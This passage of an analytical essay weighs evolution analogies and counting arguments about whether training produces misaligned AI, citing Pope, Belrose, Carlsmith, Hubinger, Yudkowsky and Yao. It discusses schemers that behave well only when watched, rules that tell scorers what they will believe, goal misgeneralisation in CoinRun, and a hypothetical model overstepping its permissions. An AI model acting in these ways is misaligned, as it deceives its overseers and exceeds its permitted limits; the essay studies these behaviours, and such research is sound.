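All these comparisons treat a genome as the counterpart of a network's weights. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this is the wrong match. Evolution changes the genes that shape a brain and how it learns, and each newborn brain then starts learning from scratch. Pope therefore compares evolution to a search over architectures and learning rules, and training a network to the learning an animal does during its life. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly compares the genome to the code that programmers write for a learning system.

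The human genome has 3 billion letters, which hold 6 billion bits at two bits per letter, while GPT-3's parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genes can't specify the strength of each one separately, and much of what an adult knows has to come from learning.

Pope also thinks brains learn much faster than evolution does. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one small change to gene frequencies. Most animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, but people pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. These figures are only illustrative, since a brain update and a generation of selection aren't equivalent units.

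He uses them to argue against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as people did, and that existing safety methods will then fail. In his view, human abilities rose sharply because evolution had produced brains that learned an enormous amount, but nearly all of that learning was lost until culture began to preserve some of it. By contrast, engineers put most of their computation into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small ones that they discard. OpenAI, for example, predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

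In Pope's comparison, people in modern surroundings are each a new training run in a new environment, with a brain built to nearly the same design as their ancestors' brains. They didn't finish training on the savannah and then move to cities, so the difference between ancient and modern behaviour doesn't directly measure how a trained system reacts to unfamiliar situations.

If Pope is right, evolution shows that a blind search can find a good learning system, and lifetime learning is the better evidence that such a system can then adjust trillions of connections successfully. Lifetime learning resembles network training more closely than evolution does, but not exactly. The brain's learning rule is unknown and may not resemble backpropagation. A child also starts with biases that evolution selected, whereas a network starts with random weights in an architecture that engineers chose.

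Language models are harder to fit into Pope's scheme than the networks that sort photographs. GPT-3 does better at many tasks when its prompt includes a few examples, even though its parameters don't change as it reads the examples. Gradient descent therefore produced something that can learn, as evolution did. In this respect, training corresponds to evolution, and learning from the prompt corresponds to lifetime learning.

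The imbalance that Pope emphasises is far smaller in this case. GPT-3's prompt holds about 2,000 word fragments, compared with a billion updates in a human generation, and it keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. But later systems can save notes or produce text on which engineers train their successors, so some of what they learn can be passed on. Pope accepts that AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data. He expects a smaller jump than the human one, because neither process would make use of so much previously wasted learning. That forecast depends on how much AI systems can contribute to research and data collection, and evolution provides little evidence about that.

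Gradient descent shares some useful properties with evolution whichever part of an organism corresponds to the weights, so judging whether search can succeed in a very large space doesn't require choosing between the two comparisons.

### Which properties the two searches share

Arthur includes neural networks among his examples of cumulative selection. His conditions fit the mutation procedure of Whitelam and colleagues well. Its changes are random, networks with low loss tend to last longer before the next successful mutation, and each network resembles the one before, which meets his condition about memory. Gradient descent meets that condition too, and its weights also change more slowly where the slope is small. But it doesn't need random variation, because it calculates a useful change instead of relying on chance to produce one.

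The table compares biological evolution with the usual way of training a network.

| Property that helps a local search | Biological evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping partial successes | Yes, through inheritance | Yes, in the weights |
| Good candidates close to one another | Often, in the small landscapes that biologists have measured | Often, in large networks that engineers chose partly because they train well |
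| Information about the slope | Only from the success or failure of variants that already exist | Calculated for every weight at each update |
| Improving many parts at once | Yes, especially with sexual reproduction | Yes, in every update |
| Using very small improvements | Only if they outweigh genetic drift | Yes, within the limits set by noise and rounding |
| Ways around traps | Drift, occasional harmful mutations, recombination and changes in the environment | Extra dimensions and noise from random batches |
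| Testing many candidates in parallel | Yes, across the whole population | Usually no, since training follows one network |
| A stable target | Often not | Usually, when a network learns from a fixed collection of data |
| Working when the score has no usable slope | Yes, if some variants still do better than others | No, unless another method estimates a slope |

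## Whether the reply also defeats counting arguments about the goals of AI

Some people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster also argue from the size of a space. They say that engineers could in principle build minds with an enormous variety of goals, that very few of these goals would suit human beings, and that training is therefore unlikely to produce a mind with one of them. If this argument is the same as Gelernter's, the success of evolution and of GPT-3 should count against it too.

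In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) pictures humanity as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, and suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia do. If we consider only minds that take up to a trillion bits to describe, he writes, any claim about all of them has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified". A claim that at least one of them has a certain property has as many chances to be true.

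That number is smaller than the number of possible settings of GPT-3. But Yudkowsky doesn't predict in the essay what training will produce. His stated moral is to avoid saying that all minds do something or that none do.

His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does predict that the preferences of a mature AI will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, 2026). The reviewer explains that human values are a small target and that current training methods aim poorly. The reviewer illustrates the first point with Hoyle's image, saying that a goal picked at random is about as likely to suit us as shuffled metal parts are to form a Boeing 747.

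### Proteins, problems and minds

Gyges thinks this repeats the creationists' mistake, and compares four arguments that move from a huge number to a pessimistic conclusion.

| Argument | What it counts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Creationist | Possible proteins or bodies | Evolution could not have found the ones that work |
| From No Free Lunch | All possible problems | No search method is better than any other |
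| Van Rooij and colleagues | The 10^270 ways a short conversation can go | Machines cannot learn human behaviour from examples |
| AI doom | Possible minds or goals | Training will not find a mind that suits people |

Gyges gives all four arguments the same answer. Nobody draws the candidates at random, and good candidates resemble one another, so a search can get from one to the next. (The third argument doesn't really belong in the table, because van Rooij and colleagues' proof doesn't rely on counting.) For AI, people write most of the training data and make new systems by modifying earlier ones they can study. A civil engineer needn't consider every arrangement of steel and concrete to know whether a bridge will hold. Gyges accepts that an AI could differ from us more than a crab does, but denies that this makes disaster nearly certain.

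Gyges also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have a random draw in mind. Gyges cites a 2013 text in which Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences would do nothing we consider worthwhile. Gyges also cites the phrase "vanishingly unlikely", reading it as a technical term for a probability close enough to zero to ignore. Neither is conclusive, because the 2013 sentence doesn't say that training generates preferences at random, and in ordinary English the phrase just means "very unlikely". The charge is fair only if Yudkowsky and Soares have no other reason for their prediction.

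### A proof that networks cannot add

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack the counting argument by showing that it would prove too much. They target a version that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed in a report on schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training only to pursue some other goal later. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas few goals would give it a reason to behave well without scheming. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

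Belrose and Pope apply the same counting argument to networks that memorise their training data, instead of to schemers. Suppose a network has to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. If the network trains on 992 of the pairs, about 10^430,096,561 rules give the right answer to all 992 and differ from one another on the rest. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of those rules gets even half of the remaining sums right. By the counting argument, training should never produce a network that can add. But networks trained on these problems do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

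Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of treating all outcomes as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. In other cases, it gives contradictory answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) passes within half a radius of the centre.

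- If every distance from the centre is equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.
- If both ends are equally likely to be anywhere on the edge, the answer is 1/3.

The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a given length depends on how we draw the chord. In the same way, the share of goals that suit people depends on how we list the goals, and training doesn't pick goals from such a list.

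A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any sensible list of possible goals. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, a vanishingly small share would give it legs. Most would produce blobs of brain. Yet legs are common, because selection favours them. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how engineers train AI systems.

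These objections need no special assumption about AI, and they defeat an argument that rests only on the number of possible goals. We can learn no more about training by picking a possible goal at random than we can about evolution by picking a possible protein at random.

### What a training score leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason why an AI would aim at something other than what its developers trained it to aim at: "there are many ways to perform well in training." This line comes from a web page that accompanies their book, and a commenter quotes it under Belrose and Pope's essay.

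Training scores a system's behaviour. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, they receive the same score, so the search can achieve the highest possible score and still produce the wrong goal. The creationists' critics never had to deal with this problem, because they only had to explain how selection found organisms that survive and reproduce, which is what selection rewards.

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that evolution is the book's main example. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. It produced people who like sweet food and sex, and for most of human history these tastes led to survival and children. People now understand what selection rewarded, but they haven't adopted it as their goal. They eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and use contraception. Someone who accepts this argument can agree with every reply to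 Gelernter. The argument even requires a powerful search, because a search that failed would not produce a capable system with the wrong goal.

So evolution is good evidence that a search can miss a goal in this way, but much weaker evidence that it nearly always will. It is a single case, and the miss was partial, since most people still care a lot about their children. Natural selection also had no way to prepare people for contraception before it existed, whereas engineers can add situations to the training data once they think of them. And if Pope is right that evolution corresponds to designing a learning system, the example is weaker evidence about training one. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that the book offers an analogy in place of a theory that data could refute. That is a fair objection to the words "no matter how it was trained", which cover methods that nobody has tried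 yet.

### Two rules that agree in training

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and has to fetch a coin from one end. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the rules "go to the coin" and "go right" both score 100%, and would still do so after a billion attempts. If the coin is then placed at a random end, "go right" succeeds only half the time. Because the two rules score the same in training, the inductive bias of the training process determines which one the robot learns. That bias may well favour "go right", because that rule doesn't require the robot to recognise coins.

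*IABIED Book Review* describes an experiment with a very similar result. In 2022 researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system still ran to the end and rarely collected it.

To fix this, the researchers only had to move the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, as a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out. That weakens what otherwise looks like a clear case for Yudkowsky and Soares. In the corridor, if the coin is on the left 2% of the time, "go right" will fail in about 20 of 1,000 attempts, and the chance that it never fails is about 1 in 600 million.

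Astronomically many bad rules would still fit those 1,000 attempts, such as going to the coin in exactly these cases and turning left in all others. The system in the experiment didn't learn anything like that, presumably because such rules are much more complicated than going to the coin. As another example, the commenter notes that developers can teach a language model to follow instructions using only English examples, and it will then follow instructions in other languages. The best answer to the claim that many goals fit the training data is that most of them don't matter, because training is heavily biased against them. The experiments on random networks and simple rules support this answer.

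But a bias towards simple rules helps only if the intended rule is simpler than the other rules that still fit the examples. Suppose developers want a system to tell the truth, and people score its answers. The rule "say what the scorers will believe" gets at least as high a score as telling the truth and might be no harder to learn. More examples won't help if the scorers make the same mistakes in all of them. Another possible rule is "go to the coin when someone is watching, and otherwise go right". It is more complicated than the intended rule, so the bias probably makes it less likely to be learned, but watched attempts can't rule it out.

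Belrose and Pope think that talk of a system's true goal is misguided anyway. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to Darwin that natural selection can't make a frog aim at flies instead of small black dots, since the two coincide in a frog's surroundings. Belrose and Pope reply that a frog has no precise inner goal for selection to get right. The frog only needs to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet.

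That is a good answer as long as the frog stays in its pond. If somebody flicks black pellets at it, the difference between flies and dots matters again, whether or not we call it a difference in goals. Similarly, an AI system that gains new abilities or takes over work from people will meet situations unlike those in its training. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is a major open question how systems behave in such situations.

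### Counting programs instead of behaviour

The example of addition also has a weakness as a reply to the argument about schemers. A network that has only memorised its training examples gets new sums wrong, so its developers notice, but a schemer would pass tests for the same reason it did well in training. Networks usually do well on new examples, but if a system is able to scheme, we would expect this whether or not it is a schemer.

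Carlsmith prefers a more modest version of the argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so unless we know something about training that makes schemers unlikely, we should take the possibility seriously. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. If we then learn that he spent another day on one of the city's 100 golf courses instead of in one of its 1,000 cinemas, we can infer that he likes golf, but very little about what he eats.

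The comparison works if the two choices are independent. If one preference explains both, the first choice is evidence about the second. For example, a preference for simple rules might explain why networks learn to add, and we would then need to ask whether it also favours schemers.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thinks a counting argument might still work, and that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. They counted each rule once, but many programs or parameter settings can implement the same rule, and far more implement a simple rule than a complex one. Suppose programs are 100 bits long. If a program for addition needs 40 bits, the other 60 can take any values, so 2^60 programs add correctly. If memorising the training answers needs 70 bits, only 2^30 programs do that, whatever they answer on other problems. The programs that add outnumber those that memorise by about a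 billion to one. Counting programs instead of rules therefore predicts, correctly, that networks generalise, so the example of addition doesn't refute this kind of counting argument.

We can count schemers in the same way. Suppose that ten bits specify a system's goal, so there are 1,024 possible goals, and its developers intended only one of them. A schemer can have any of the other 1,023, but it also needs machinery for working out when to hide its goal, and each bit of machinery halves the number of such programs. Schemers outnumber well-behaved systems by about 32 to 1 if the machinery takes five bits, but are outnumbered by about 32 to 1 if it takes 15. These numbers are invented, but they show that we can't tell which group is larger from the number of possible goals without also knowing how many bits the machinery takes.

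One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that scheming would require almost nothing extra of a very capable AI, because it will already be able to plan ahead and understand its own situation. Belrose and Pope think it would require a lot. They say that a general ability to pursue any goal takes up a lot of a network's resources, and that networks do better by learning habits that suit their task. Networks also tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. And deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. This last point applies less to recent models that write out their reasoning over many steps.

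Neither side can settle this by calculation yet. Carlsmith finds most discussions of simplicity too vague about what it means. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down, but nobody knows how to measure that for a goal inside a large network. Belrose and Pope put the chance that schemers will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident given how brief their evidence about training is, while "vanishingly unlikely" is too confident in the other direction.

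### The claim that safe systems have measure zero

In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao goes further than Yudkowsky and claims to prove that safe settings of a neural network have measure zero. This would mean that they take up no volume in the space of settings, as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so a random draw has no chance of hitting one. Yao concludes that finding a safe network with a million parameters would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is of this kind. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

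Yao considers a network that stays safe even if its inputs are off by some small amount. He argues that a tiny change to the parameters can always make the network fail this test, so the safe settings have zero volume. This is wrong for a network with safety margin to spare, because a small enough change uses up only part of the margin. Suppose a controller multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a weight w, and an accident happens if the result is more than 1. To stay safe when the input is up to 0.1 too high, w must be at most 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Every weight from 0 to 0.9 is therefore safe, and a weight drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2 has about a 45% chance of being safe.

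Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim that safe policies have measure zero. Of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%, so random guessing would find one in about 270 tries. If safe policies had measure zero, there should have been none. Yao nevertheless presents the result as support because the share is small.

A second argument is that training follows a thin path through the space and will almost surely miss a set as thin as the safe one. Even if the safe set were that thin, this would hold only for paths that are independent of it. In the earlier example of a program that should turn 2 into 6, the only correct weight is exactly 3, which has measure zero on the number line. Gradient descent got to 2.92 in two steps because the slope pointed toward 3.

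Yao also assumes that exactly one rule is safe and divides 1 by the number of possible rules. For ten yes-or-no inputs, this gives a share of about 1 in 10^308. There is also only one correct rule for adding four-digit numbers, so by this reasoning no network could learn to add. Yao's example of a safe rule always outputs 0, which a network can do if the weights in its last layer are all zero.

Yao also proves that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can verify the safety of every network. Yao defends this focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable system with bad aims would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst situations a network might meet. But the theorem is about the networks that are hardest to check, and engineers could try to build networks that are easier to check.

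### What a single failed test can show

Tests of real systems could provide better evidence about their goals than counting does, but a single test result is weak evidence. If a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within its permissions, the developer learns little about the model's goals from that result alone.

This would be evidence that training can produce a capable system that doesn't dependably do what its developers want, but it couldn't show how often this happens. Suppose one person thinks nearly every such system will overstep its limits in tests, and another thinks half of them will. The first would give this result a probability of about 1 and the second 1/2, so the result would favour the first view by a factor of only two. The factor would be even smaller if people were more likely to hear about models that fail such tests than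 about models that pass.

The result also wouldn't show why the model overstepped. It might have learned to finish tasks by whatever means worked, as the system in CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level. It might also have misunderstood the limits, or had some goal that conflicted with them. To tell these apart, researchers could state the limits more clearly, or train the model to respect them in some situations and test it in quite different ones. Finding the problem before release would support Gyges's view that developers can study what they have built. But it wouldn't settle the dispute over schemers, which is about faults that don't show up in tests.
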